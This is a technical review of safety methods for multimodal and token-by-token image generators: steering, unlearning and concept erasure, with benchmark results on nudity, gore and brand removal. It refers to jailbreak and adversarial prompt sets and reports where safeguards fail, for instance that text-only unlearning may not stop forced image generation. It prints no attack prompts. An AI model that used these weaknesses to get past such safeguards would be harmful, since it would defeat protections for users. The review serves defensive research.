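Chrabąszcz and colleagues say that steering both parts works best, but on Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone led to fewer harmful pictures than steering both. On Infinity, steering either part alone was not enough. If this holds for other autoregressive models, changing only the representation of the prompt, as Poppi and colleagues did, may not protect a unified generator. However, the comparison used the same strength and gate for all three versions, and each part might do better with its own settings.

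A fixed vector also ignores how a picture changes as it forms. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, recalculate the steering direction at every step. They tested FLUX1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither is autoregressive. Both are flow models, which predict a velocity, the direction in which a half-finished picture should change next. The method asks the model for this velocity under the user's prompt, under a safe concept such as "clothed" and under an unwanted one such as "nude", and combines them:

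$$v^* = v_{\text{user}} + a\,(v_{\text{safe}} - v_{\text{user}}) - b\,(v_{\text{unwanted}} - v_{\text{user}})$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the strength of attraction and repulsion. If a user asks outright for a nude, $v_{\text{unwanted}}$ and $v_{\text{user}}$ are nearly the same, so the last term almost vanishes and most of the steering comes from the attraction.

| Model | Ring-a-Bell | P4D |
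|---|---|---|
| FLUX1 | 70.7% → 37.3% | 55.7% → 24.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 47.3% → 29.0% | 44.3% → 23.4% |

*Share of pictures in which a classifier detected nudity before and after steering, on two sets of adversarial prompts, from Facchiano and colleagues.*

Steering roughly halved the rates of nudity in most cases, but many pictures still contained it. Steering didn't make pictures match harmless prompts less well, but it did change the pictures, with FIDs of 34.2 and 46.4 relative to the unsteered models' output.

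Facchiano and colleagues present a fixed steering vector as a special case of their method, but they change the velocity the model predicts, not its internal activations. Janus-Pro doesn't predict a velocity, so the nearest equivalent would be to combine its image-token scores under several prompts, which is close to negative prompting.

Each steering step also needs extra runs of the model. *MidSteer* (2026) avoids these extra runs for fixed directions. It covers both language and vision models and treats concept erasure as a form of steering that removes the part of an activation lying along the concept's direction. At some layers, developers can build this operation into the weights, which keeps the model from running slower and makes the distinction between steering and editing largely a matter of convenience.

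### Text vectors on image tokens

The most direct test of steering in unified generators involves no safety concepts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tests eight concepts, such as happy or sad, clean or dirty, and left or right, in Liquid, Emu3.5 and UniAR. UniAR is an all-token model whose image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language.

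To find a text vector for emotion, the researchers subtracted the activations for 100 sentences like "a person is sad" from those for matching sentences with "happy". To find an image vector, they edited 100 pictures to look happy and to look sad, and averaged each picture's activations over its image tokens. They then added each vector to the tokens that a model was generating, both in the vector's own modality and in the other one. A language model compared the steered and unsteered outputs and picked the one that showed more of the concept.

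At UniAR's middle layers, text vectors were 84% as effective on pictures as image vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered pictures better than image vectors did, mostly because the image vectors were weak. Vectors for emotion, cleanness and chaos all carried over well from text to pictures, but those for left and right hardly did. This is encouraging for harms that affect a whole scene, such as gore, but less so for harms that depend on where things are relative to each other.

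Text vectors affected pictures most at the middle layers in all three models. This fits the earlier prediction that text-based interventions would work better there than near the output.

Text and images still occupy separate regions inside these models. In UniAR, the average activation for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. The two modalities do share a direction from sad to happy, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 between the text and image versions. Centring corrected this kind of offset between text and images for user-supplied pictures. Adding a plain vector doesn't require that correction, but without it, a gate calibrated on text would probably misfire on image tokens.

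Text and image vectors for a concept don't have to point in similar directions for steering to transfer. In Emu3.5, they were nearly at right angles for most concepts, yet the text vectors still steered images. Cheng and colleagues found something similar within text, where refusal vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 acted through largely the same connections. Low similarity, such as that between text and image features for the same concept in vision-language encoders, is therefore a reason to doubt transfer but doesn't rule it out.

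Zeng and colleagues also tried vectors for properties that only language has. A vector from colloquial to formal wording gave people in UniAR's pictures more formal clothes. One from English to French produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, and made people look more feminine. A refusal direction is probably more like these than like the vectors for emotion or cleanness, since it concerns how a model answers. Its effect on a picture could be just as indirect, and might not make the picture safer.

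Separate weights for images don't necessarily prevent this kind of transfer. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li (2026) found that text vectors steered pictures well in Bagel, which has a separate branch for image generation, but image vectors worked poorly on text.

No published study appears to have steered Janus-Pro, Emu3, Bagel or a similar model with a refusal direction or any other safety direction. The closest work is the method described above, which removes harmful directions from the codebooks of Janus-Pro and Emu3, but it edits stored vectors instead of activations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a safety intervention found in text should carry over to visual abilities, but they didn't test one.

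Researchers could run that test with existing materials. They could derive a content direction from the matched prompts from Chrabąszcz and colleagues, and a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Adding each direction to the image tokens in forced image mode, with both signs, would show whether either one makes harmful requests produce safer pictures. The comparison should include random vectors, with strengths set so that every vector damages harmless pictures equally. Otherwise, a vector could appear to improve safety by ruining the image, as the random one partly did in Qwen-Image.

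## Experiments on unlearning across text and images

Unlearning ideally produces the model that developers would have obtained by training from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining is usually too expensive, so they adjust the finished model instead. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective as the sum of a forget term, which suppresses the unwanted responses, and a retain term, which preserves the model's other abilities.

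### How the main methods work

Ordinary training makes the answers in a dataset more likely. Gradient ascent does the reverse on a forget set, a collection of examples whose answers the model should lose. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, combined it with two other terms:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the negative log probability of a harmful answer, and $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the same quantity for a fixed refusal of the same request. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output on harmless inputs has moved from the original model's.

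Suppose a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.1. The loss is −0.11 + 2.30 + 0, or 2.19. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ rises to 0.05, the loss falls to −2.15. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower the loss by another 2.30 but make almost no practical difference. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, which is why it can damage the rest of the model.

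Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the unwanted answer less likely, but its effect weakens as the answer's probability falls below its level in the original model. Researchers can also use DPO for this by pairing the true answer with a false one and marking the false one as preferred. A simpler method trains the model to reply "I don't know".

At one chosen layer, RMU turns the activations for an unwanted subject into noise and keeps the activations for other examples near their original values.

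### Forgetting facts about people and places

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built a benchmark called UNLINK-VL from facts that vision-language models had already learned. It covers 250 entities, including people, landmarks and albums, that the tested models could recognise from either a name or a picture. Each fact appears in two versions of a question. For example, a model is asked where Taylor Swift was born, and is also shown a photograph of her and asked where the person in the image was born.

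One copy of Qwen3-VL-8B was trained to forget the facts using text alone. Another was trained on the same passages with pictures in place of the names. The test used pictures that did not appear in training.

| Method | Text training, text questions | Text training, picture questions | Picture training, picture questions | Picture training, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
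| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| "I don't know" | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

*Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten when training changed all the weights, from Liu and colleagues. Lower means more forgetting.*

Liu and colleagues also ran each method with LoRA. Averaged over all eight runs, text-only unlearning removed 29.8% of the original accuracy on text questions but only 8.5% on picture questions. Unlearning with pictures removed 31.3% on picture questions and 19.1% on text questions. About 29% of the effect therefore carried over from text to pictures, compared with 61% in the other direction. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same asymmetry.

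One possible reason is that training with a picture weakens the step where the model recalls a fact about a person it has recognised, and the model also uses that step to answer text questions. Training on a name may weaken only the link from the name to the fact. The accuracy scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

Even within one modality, unlearning was only partial. After text-only NPO, the most effective method, Qwen still answered about half of the text questions correctly, and 55.6% when they were reworded. Its accuracy on related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 82.3% to 67.4%.

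### Where the model learned the fact

Real facts usually reach a model through both text and pictures, so researchers can't tell which modality it learned them from. To avoid this problem, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people for *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4b to name each person from written descriptions and another from pictures.

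What the models learned in one modality carried over only partly to the other. In a version of the experiment that also taught the people's favourite numbers, both copies named everyone correctly in the modality used for training. The copy trained on descriptions named 35% to 36% of the people from pictures, while the copy trained on pictures named 62% to 68% from descriptions. In separate tests, larger models were more accurate in both modalities, but the share that carried over hardly changed.

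Wen and colleagues then tried to make the models forget the names. Gradient ascent was hard to tune and badly damaged the models, so they trained each copy to give the people different names and measured how often it still gave the original ones. When the unlearning data was in the same modality the model had learned from, accuracy fell by similar proportions on pictures and descriptions. When a model had learned from pictures but the unlearning data consisted of descriptions, accuracy fell on descriptions but changed little on pictures. Likewise, when a model had learned from descriptions but the unlearning data consisted of pictures, accuracy fell less on descriptions than on pictures.

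If this also holds for image generation, it would be a problem for text-only unlearning in unified generators. A model probably learns what a cartoon character looks like mainly from captioned pictures, so text-only unlearning might remove its ability to write about the character while leaving most of its ability to draw it.

### Forgetting how to answer harmful requests

Earlier results on safety were much more encouraging. Chakraborty and colleagues used their three-part loss to train two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, on written requests and answers alone. They then attacked the models with harmful requests that included pictures.

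| Attack set | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% → 7.5% | 54.9% → 2.1% |
| miniJailBreakV | 37.5% → 1.8% | 40.7% → 1.6% |

*Share of attacks with pictures that the classifier Llama Guard judged successful before and after text-only unlearning, from Chakraborty and colleagues.*

Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed within half a point of the original. Unlearning with pictures took more than six times as long as unlearning with text alone and worked less well, with Jailbreak in Pieces attacks still succeeding against LLaVA-1.5 28.5% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that multimodal data added no benefit, but the pictures they used for unlearning came from one small set of images containing written instructions. They acknowledged that the narrow range of harms in this data probably explains the weaker result.

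In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same loss in both directions on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. After text-only unlearning, all three models answered fewer than 5% of 500 harmful requests from FigStep, a set of attacks that show the request as text in an image. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from 86% to 1%.

Unlearning with pictures carried over less reliably to 72 written requests.

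| Model | Answered without refusing | Judged unsafe by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 100.0% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

*Responses to written requests before and after unlearning with pictures, from Balaji and colleagues.*

This asymmetry is the opposite of the one in UNLINK-VL. However, Balaji and colleagues used different training data and different kinds of test for the two directions, so modality may not be the cause. Some of the written requests also sound legitimate, such as a question about the materials needed for controlled demolitions in mining. A model that answers such a question hasn't necessarily failed to unlearn anything harmful.

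The strong transfer from text to pictures also depended on the attack. Balaji and colleagues tested the text-unlearned models on 90 new images of written requests, which included role-play, obfuscated wording and several languages. The models answered 57.7% to 69.2% of them without refusing, and Llama Guard judged 16.3% to 39.4% of the responses unsafe.

Neither a search for refusal phrases nor Llama Guard is a reliable measure by itself. The phrase search counts meaningless output as a successful attack, and after unlearning, Llama Guard missed 74% of the responses that human annotators judged unsafe. The annotators still found that the share of unsafe responses fell by 36 percentage points across the sampled tests.

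Balaji and colleagues also tried training only selected weights. Their method, CrossInf, uses gradients to estimate which parts of the model link the training examples to a small set of examples in the other modality, then trains only those parts. After unlearning with pictures, Llama Guard classified 1.4% of LLaVA's answers to written requests as unsafe, down from 13.9%, but the share of requests LLaVA answered without refusing rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. CrossInf needs some data from the second modality to choose the weights, but doesn't train on it.

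### A habit of refusing or a lost fact

The two safety studies trained models to give a fixed refusal, while the studies of people and places targeted particular facts. This may explain part of the difference. The same refusal fits any harmful request, so it can spread to pictures if the model represents harmful pictures and text in similar ways. To forget a birthplace, the model must lose a specific answer no matter how the question identifies the person.

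Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, without gradient ascent, also worked well in one of Chakraborty and colleagues' comparisons. Training on a varied set of harmful requests that included pictures reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate on Jailbreak in Pieces to 7.9%, almost the same as text-only unlearning. After fine-tuning on the narrower picture set, the rate was 61.1%, compared with 28.5% after unlearning on the same pictures, so gradient ascent helped there.

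LLaVA's activations also suggest that unlearning changed how the model answers rather than the knowledge stored in it. Balaji and colleagues compared its activations on harmful pictures before and after text-only unlearning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when nothing has changed. The similarity was still 0.95, although the model had almost stopped answering the FigStep requests. In all three models, unlearning changed the late layers most.

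But UNLINK-VL complicates this explanation, because one of its methods also trains a habit, that of saying "I don't know". When all the weights were trainable, this method removed 37.8% of Qwen's accuracy on text questions and 12.1% on picture questions. The habit applied to 250 entities, so the model had to recognise the right person or place before abstaining. A habit that covers harmful requests in general may carry over more easily than one that depends on recognising particular things.

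Stronger unlearning may also transfer better from text to images. For all four methods in UNLINK-VL, training all the weights caused more forgetting than LoRA, and a larger share of that forgetting carried over to images. The safety studies suppressed most harmful answers, whereas even the strongest method in UNLINK-VL left the model with about half of its original accuracy.

If text-only unlearning mostly teaches a model to refuse in words, it offers little protection when software forces the model to generate an image. Aerni and colleagues found this weakness in ordinary refusal training.

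### How far the numbers can be trusted

Tests can make unlearning look more successful than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common problems in these tests and presents GEMMU, a benchmark designed to avoid them.

The first problem is testing on the training examples. A model may stop recognising the five photographs of Tokyo Tower used in training and still recognise a sixth. GEMMU therefore uses five pictures of each subject for training and ten others for testing. Results on training and test examples differed much more for questions with pictures than for text-only questions.

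Many benchmarks also teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Chew and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost such facts much faster than facts from their original training. They also proved that, under certain conditions, removing original knowledge must damage other knowledge. One condition is that useful knowledge declines as the weights move away from their original values. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

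Using the same training settings for every method can also distort comparisons between them. At one learning rate, RMU clearly beat a version of gradient ascent that limits changes to other answers, but the result reversed when the rate was five times higher.

Chew and colleagues compared nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, choosing settings separately for each method. The training data included questions with and without pictures.

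| Method | LLaVA-1.5, picture / text | Qwen3-VL-8B, picture / text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with training on retained facts | 92.9% / 100.0% | 93.3% / 86.1% |
| SCRUB | 77.3% / 15.2% | 97.5% / 58.5% |
| "I don't know" | 50.6% / 32.6% | 64.6% / 38.0% |
| NPO | 16.4% / 34.2% | 56.1% / 46.2% |
| RMU | 95.3% / 12.8% | 96.2% / 1.9% |

*Share of the original score lost on facts to be forgotten, for five of the nine methods, from Chew and colleagues. SCRUB trains the model to differ from a frozen copy on these facts and match it on others.*

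RMU made Qwen almost unable to answer questions about a subject shown in a picture, but the model could still answer nearly all the same questions when the questions named the subject. This counts against the earlier suggestion that scrambling activations in shared layers would affect both modalities, since RMU acted on a shared layer here (layer 7). The first method in the table suppressed answers to both kinds of question, but it also reduced Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice picture questions about subjects it was supposed to remember, from 86.7% to 56.7%.

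Some researchers want a model to forget a subject in only one modality. *MMUnlearner* (2025) counts unlearning as successful when the model can no longer recognise the subject in pictures but keeps its written knowledge about it. A privacy team might want this so that a model can discuss a public figure but not identify the person in photographs. Low transfer between modalities is therefore a failure only when the goal is to remove the knowledge altogether.

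UNLINK-VL avoids most of the problems that Chew and colleagues describe. It uses real facts, separate pictures for training and testing, and a learning rate chosen for each method, but it has only one test picture per entity. Wen and colleagues tested with new pictures and descriptions, but their invented people were probably easier to forget than real ones. Balaji and colleagues used the same learning rate and loss weights for all three models, so the differences between architectures may partly reflect those settings.

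### From reading pictures to drawing them

All these unlearning studies vary how a question identifies its subject, but they test only the model's written answers, not the images it generates. Forgetting may fail to carry over from text questions to picture questions because the vision encoder provides another way to reach the same fact. Janus-Pro doesn't use that encoder when it generates an image from a written prompt, so these results don't establish how much text-only unlearning would affect its images.

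No study appears to have made a unified generator forget something through text and then tested whether the model could still draw it. In the closest study, *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) added knowledge to Janus-Pro-7B instead of removing it. They used LoRA to train the language backbone on poetry, medical abstracts or Welsh Wikipedia, and compared the model's pictures before and after.

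After the Welsh training, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell from 40.7 to 9.6 on Welsh passages it hadn't seen. But the pictures it generated from a fixed set of prompts hardly changed. The three kinds of text training changed the pictures by less than 2 on a scale where training on a new visual style changed them by 18.7.

The model also couldn't use the Welsh it had learned to generate images. On 30 Welsh prompts, a score for how well the pictures matched the English meaning rose from 10.7 to 11.1. This gain closed only 3% of the gap between Welsh and English prompts and was about twice its margin of error. Different Welsh prompts produced different pictures, but all of them looked much like the output for an empty prompt.

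These results suggest that small changes made through text, even in shared layers, may leave drawing largely intact. They are weaker evidence about unlearning, because the model was trained to predict Welsh passages, not to follow Welsh instructions. Gradient ascent and RMU also disrupt a model in ways that ordinary training doesn't. Colasurdo and colleagues tested only Janus-Pro, mostly with one run per condition, and they call the behaviour of all-token models such as Chameleon the central open question.

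The order of training also made a large difference. When Colasurdo and colleagues continued training the Welsh version on anime pictures, its perplexity on Welsh rose from 9.56 to 4,634, far above the original model's 40.7. When asked to continue an English sentence, it produced only blank space, yet it drew normally in the new style. The same picture training had barely changed the original model's English.

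Penalising changes to the model's English predictions during the picture training prevented the damage to English, which the original model already knew. It did not protect the Welsh that the model had just learned, and Welsh perplexity still ended at 168.8. Training on pictures could disrupt a recent text-only safety change in the same way, so developers would need to test that change again after updating the image generator.

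## Concept erasure in models that generate images token by token

Developers who want a unified generator to stop drawing something can train it directly on image tokens instead of relying on text training to affect its images. Concept erasure does this, and it is the best-developed example of reusing a safety method in models that generate images token by token. Most erasure methods were first developed for diffusion models, and copying them over without changes did not work.

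### Erasure in diffusion models

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, the usual starting point. ESD trains a student copy of the model towards the reversed-guidance target given earlier. The frozen teacher supplies this target, so developers need the concept's name but no pictures. To erase an artist's style, the 2023 experiments used the artist's name as the prompt and trained for 1,000 steps, changing only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the half-finished picture.

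According to Bau Lab's project page for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ESD removed more nudity than filtering the training data did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. ESD sometimes could not fully erase broader concepts, such as a whole class of objects, without interfering with other concepts.

ESD is also much less effective on some newer models. *BEM* (2026) reprints results from *GEM* (2026) for FLUX, a flow model. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get past concept erasure, ESD lowered the share of unsafe pictures only from 63.9% to 62.1%. On the MMA-Diffusion attacks, it cut the share from 27.4% to 14.0%. *GEM* points out that ESD is inefficient because the sampler must run to an intermediate step before every update, and the student then learns from that step alone. *GEM* instead trains on the whole path from noise to picture, an idea that also turned out to matter for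 image tokens.

### Why a direct copy fails

Many concept erasure methods for diffusion models edit cross-attention layers. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) points out that token-by-token models have no counterpart to these layers. Their image tokens attend to the prompt through the same attention that connects them to each other. Erasure methods for diffusion models can also act on the whole image at every step, which isn't possible when a model generates one token at a time.

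*EAR* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) applied ESD to randomly chosen image tokens in Janus-Pro. Parts of the images became meaningless, and a model trained to erase "nudity" still generated nudity when the prompt contained the word "naked".

Shakibania and colleagues trace the damage to the two predictions used to compute the target. In a diffusion model, the teacher makes both from the same half-finished picture, one with the concept in the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The simplest adaptation to image tokens runs the teacher separately for each prompt, so the two predictions continue different pictures. For example, the first run might be halfway through a red drinks can while the second is halfway through a landscape. The gap between their next-token scores then reflects the difference between a can and a landscape as well as the effect of the words "Coca-Cola". This unstable target ruined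 Liquid's pictures well before the Coca-Cola logo disappeared from them.

Slow training is another obstacle. The closest equivalent of ESD's single denoising step is a single image token, and most tokens in a picture have little to do with the concept being erased. Even after Shakibania and colleagues fixed the mismatch between the pictures, training on single tokens erased nothing in the first 40 steps.

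### How Obliviate works

Shakibania and colleagues' method, Obliviate, gives both predictions the same picture to continue. The frozen teacher first draws a complete picture from a prompt that names the concept. It then reads that picture's tokens twice, once after the concept prompt and once after an empty prompt, and scores every possible next token at each position. The target combines the two sets of scores:

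$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(z_c - z_{\varnothing})$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_\varnothing$ are the scores with the concept prompt and the empty prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

For example, suppose a codebook has only three image tokens, with scores of (3, 1, 0) under the concept prompt and (1, 1, 1) under the empty prompt. The difference is (2, 0, −1), so with $\eta = 2$ the target is (−3, 1, 3). The first token's probability falls from 0.844 to 0.002. The third token's probability, which the concept prompt had lowered, rises from 0.042 to 0.879. The second token's barely changes, from 0.114 to 0.119.

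At a position where the concept doesn't change any score, the target equals the teacher's ordinary prediction, so training gives the student no reason to change its output. A patch of tabletop next to the can should therefore change little.

Sharing the picture also matches how these models already generate images, since ordinary guidance in Janus-Pro compares scores computed with the prompt and with a blank prompt for the same picture. The mismatch came from the copied erasure procedure, and token-by-token generation doesn't require it.

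The causal mask solves the speed problem by letting the student process a finished picture in one pass and make a prediction at every position. One picture therefore provides 576 training signals in Janus-Pro and 1,024 in Liquid. With this change, erasure on Liquid showed results within 20 steps.

Ordinary language-model training would pick one token from the target and make the student more likely to produce it. But many image tokens look nearly alike, so treating one as the only right answer is misleading. Obliviate matches the student's whole distribution to the target's at each of the $N$ positions:

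$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{(k)}_{\text{target}} \,\|\, p^{(k)}_{\text{student}}\bigr)$$

In the three-token example, the loss starts at about 2.66 and would reach 0 if the student matched the target exactly. On Liquid, matching distributions instead of single tokens lowered nudity on Ring-A-Bell only from 5.3% to 3.2%. The main benefit was better image quality. FID fell from 23.2 to 15.4, compared with 14.2 for the unedited model.

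Developers still have to tune Obliviate for each model. It needed an $\eta$ of 2 on Liquid, 1 on Emu3-Gen (the version of Emu3 fine-tuned to generate images) and about 10 on Janus-Pro. Doubling $\eta$ on Emu3-Gen cut nudity on Ring-A-Bell from 11.6% to 5.3% but raised the FID from 15.3 to 25.6.

The wording of the concept prompt mattered even more. For nudity, a detailed description worked better than a short one, and on Emu3-Gen it lowered the average detection rate from 27.8% to 4.8%. For Coca-Cola, a detailed description worked worse. The brand appeared in 4.1% of Emu3-Gen's pictures after training on the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", but in 91.2% after training on a description of the white lettering and red background.

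### Guidance without training

Some methods leave the weights alone and change the scores while the model draws. Negative prompting puts the unwanted concept where ordinary guidance would use an empty prompt:

$$z = z_{\text{neg}} + s\,(z_{\text{user}} - z_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $z_{\text{user}}$ and $z_{\text{neg}}$ are the scores with the user's prompt and the negative prompt, and $s$ is the guidance strength. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) explains that, in diffusion models, the negative prompt is both the starting point and what guidance moves away from. So if a user's prompt is identical to the negative prompt, the bracket is zero and the model generates the unwanted concept.

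Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a safety term to ordinary guidance and applies it only where the prediction points towards the concept. Shakibania and colleagues had to remove two of its features to use it on image tokens. One feature delays the safety term during the first steps so that the overall composition can form. A token-by-token model draws the top of the picture in those steps, so the delay would leave that part unprotected. The other feature accumulates the correction over repeated passes at the same spot, but a token-by-token model visits each spot only once.

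These methods need no training, but anyone who runs an open model can leave them out. Erasure is harder to avoid because it changes the model's weights.

### Results on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro

Shakibania and colleagues compared Obliviate with both kinds of guidance, Fan and colleagues' EAR, and supervised fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, they inserted the concept at random places in 1,000 harmless prompts and trained the model to generate the image it would have generated without the insertion.

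| Method | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% / 14.2 | 82.1% / 12.1 | 55.8% / 12.4 |
| Negative prompting | 35.8% / 16.2 | 24.2% / 15.8 | 19.0% / 13.7 |
| Adapted SLD | 59.0% / 15.1 | 48.4% / 15.1 | 22.1% / 18.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.3% / 14.6 | 61.1% / 12.8 | 51.0% / 11.9 |
| EAR | – | – | 11.6% / 31.6 |
| Obliviate | 3.2% / 15.4 | 11.6% / 15.3 | 1.1% / 12.3 |

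*Share of Ring-A-Bell prompts for which a classifier found nudity / FID, from Shakibania and colleagues. Lower is better for both.*

Obliviate reduced nudity the most on all three models. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 95 prompts, so the number of Liquid's images with nudity fell from 87 to 3 with Obliviate and to 43 with supervised fine-tuning. Image quality dropped slightly on Liquid, noticeably on Emu3-Gen, and not at all on Janus-Pro.

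Obliviate's advantage over simple guidance varied by model on the more direct requests in T2I-RiskyPrompt, a set of risky prompts that people have checked. On Liquid, Obliviate lowered nudity from 45.8% to 3.7%, while negative prompting lowered it to 17.7%. On Janus-Pro, the two methods were almost equal, with Obliviate lowering nudity from 62.1% to 18.1% and negative prompting lowering it to 18.5%.

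The type of concept made a larger difference than the choice of model.

| Concept | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 87.7% → 39.1% (16.8) | 86.9% → 56.8% (16.2) | 94.7% → 77.8% (14.2) |
| Coca-Cola | 94.6% → 5.2% (14.3) | 98.7% → 4.1% (14.2) | 87.8% → 0.2% (11.8) |

*Concept detection rates before and after Obliviate, with the FID after erasure in brackets, from Shakibania and colleagues.*

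Obliviate almost eliminated the Coca-Cola brand but left gore in more than three quarters of Janus-Pro's pictures. Shakibania and colleagues attribute the success with the brand to its simple shapes and colours, which take up a small part of the picture. Gore can take many forms and spread through a whole scene. Some of the pictures counted as gory may not be, because the classifier flags other disturbing content as well as blood. The other methods did worse on Janus-Pro, leaving gore in 85.0% to 90.9% of pictures.

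Erasure also worked less well when several kinds of object were erased together. Shakibania and colleagues merged separately trained LoRA weights for up to five kinds of object, such as parachutes and French horns, in Janus-Pro. The average detection rate for erased objects was 0% with one or two kinds erased, 12.2% with three, 25.1% with four and 47.6% with five. FID didn't get worse, but the score on GenEval, which measures whether pictures contain the objects named in the prompt, fell from 79.4 to about 74 or 75. A developer would probably want to block far more than five subjects, so merging isn't yet practical.

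### Other methods for image tokens

EAR came out a year before Obliviate and also adapts ESD. It uses a harmless version of the same prompt, for example with the church replaced by something else, instead of an empty prompt. It divides the image tokens into windows, adds up the loss within each window, and ignores windows with a low loss because they probably don't contain the concept. The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

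Fan and colleagues applied EAR by training only the first five layers of Janus-Pro's backbone. On 1,539 prompts that hint at nudity, the number of nude pictures fell from 888 to 382, but the FID rose from 25.4 to 50.4. Churches and Van Gogh's style were easier to erase. Before erasure, a classifier recognised them in every picture. Afterwards, it recognised churches in 11% of pictures and Van Gogh's style in 8%, with FIDs of 29.6 and 32.3. But when Shakibania and colleagues used EAR to erase Coca-Cola, 85.6% of the pictures still showed the brand.

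#### Preference training

Han and colleagues borrowed DPO, the preference training described earlier, from language models and used it on LlamaGen, a token-by-token model that only generates images. For each preference pair, LlamaGen generated an image that contained the unwanted concept. A multimodal model then described the image and removed the concept from the description, and LlamaGen generated the preferred image from the edited description.

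Ordinary DPO collapsed during training. Han and colleagues blame the way it sums log probabilities over all the image tokens. Rao and Rachuri suspected the same cause when DPO failed to improve Janus-Pro's images. Training became stable when Han and colleagues averaged over the tokens instead. They also dropped random words from the prompts so that the model would learn from the difference between the images and not just from particular wording.

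The method reduced the number of nude body parts in LlamaGen's pictures by 82.9%. The side effects varied between concepts. After cars were erased, a classifier recognised 4.7% of the pictures of cars and 97.5% of the pictures of other things. After dogs were erased, it recognised 19.8% of the pictures of dogs and 63.8% of the pictures of other things.

This is the clearest case of a text technique that works on image tokens after modest changes. It is also relevant to Shakibania and colleagues' claim that language-model erasure methods don't transfer without adaptation. They cite the length and spatial structure of image sequences, but they didn't include a text unlearning method such as RMU in their comparisons, so their argument is plausible but not directly tested.

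#### Next-scale models

Next-scale models also predict image tokens, but they begin with one token for the whole picture, then predict a 2 × 2 grid, then larger grids that add detail. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Safety Gap* that directly copying diffusion erasure also fails in these models. In Infinity, the image generator from the steering experiments, small mismatches in the coarse grids grew in the finer ones until the picture collapsed.

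They also solved this by giving both predictions the same picture, but they chose a harmless one. The teacher draws it from a prompt without the concept, and the student learns to continue it the same way when the prompt contains the concept. Their full method, S-VARE, skips tokens that are already close enough to the target. A second loss keeps predictions on harmless prompts near their original values.

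S-VARE reduced the number of sensitive body parts detected in images generated from ordinary test prompts from 158 to 5, and the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts from 75.9% to 7.4%. FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose only from 31.1 to 32.8.

Zhong and colleagues then combined older diffusion losses with the same shared picture. The cross-attention version of ESD reduced the 158 detections to 26, with an FID of 33.8, so much of the improvement seems to come from the shared picture rather than the new losses. But ESD also removed much more than nudity. It cut detections of ordinary body parts, such as feet, from 112 to 6, while S-VARE reduced them only to 57.

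Obliviate and S-VARE differ in which picture they share. Zhong and colleagues tried sharing harmful pictures, as Obliviate does, and found that this prevented only some of the collapse. The two methods use different models and losses, so this doesn't settle which choice is better. The choice may affect robustness, though, because only Obliviate trains its student, throughout training, to turn away from a picture that has started to go wrong.

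*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) later found the same build-up of errors. It reports that a stabilised form of fine-tuning still changed the style of unrelated pictures when applied to the full model. Its method therefore trains only the parts of the model where it has located the concept.

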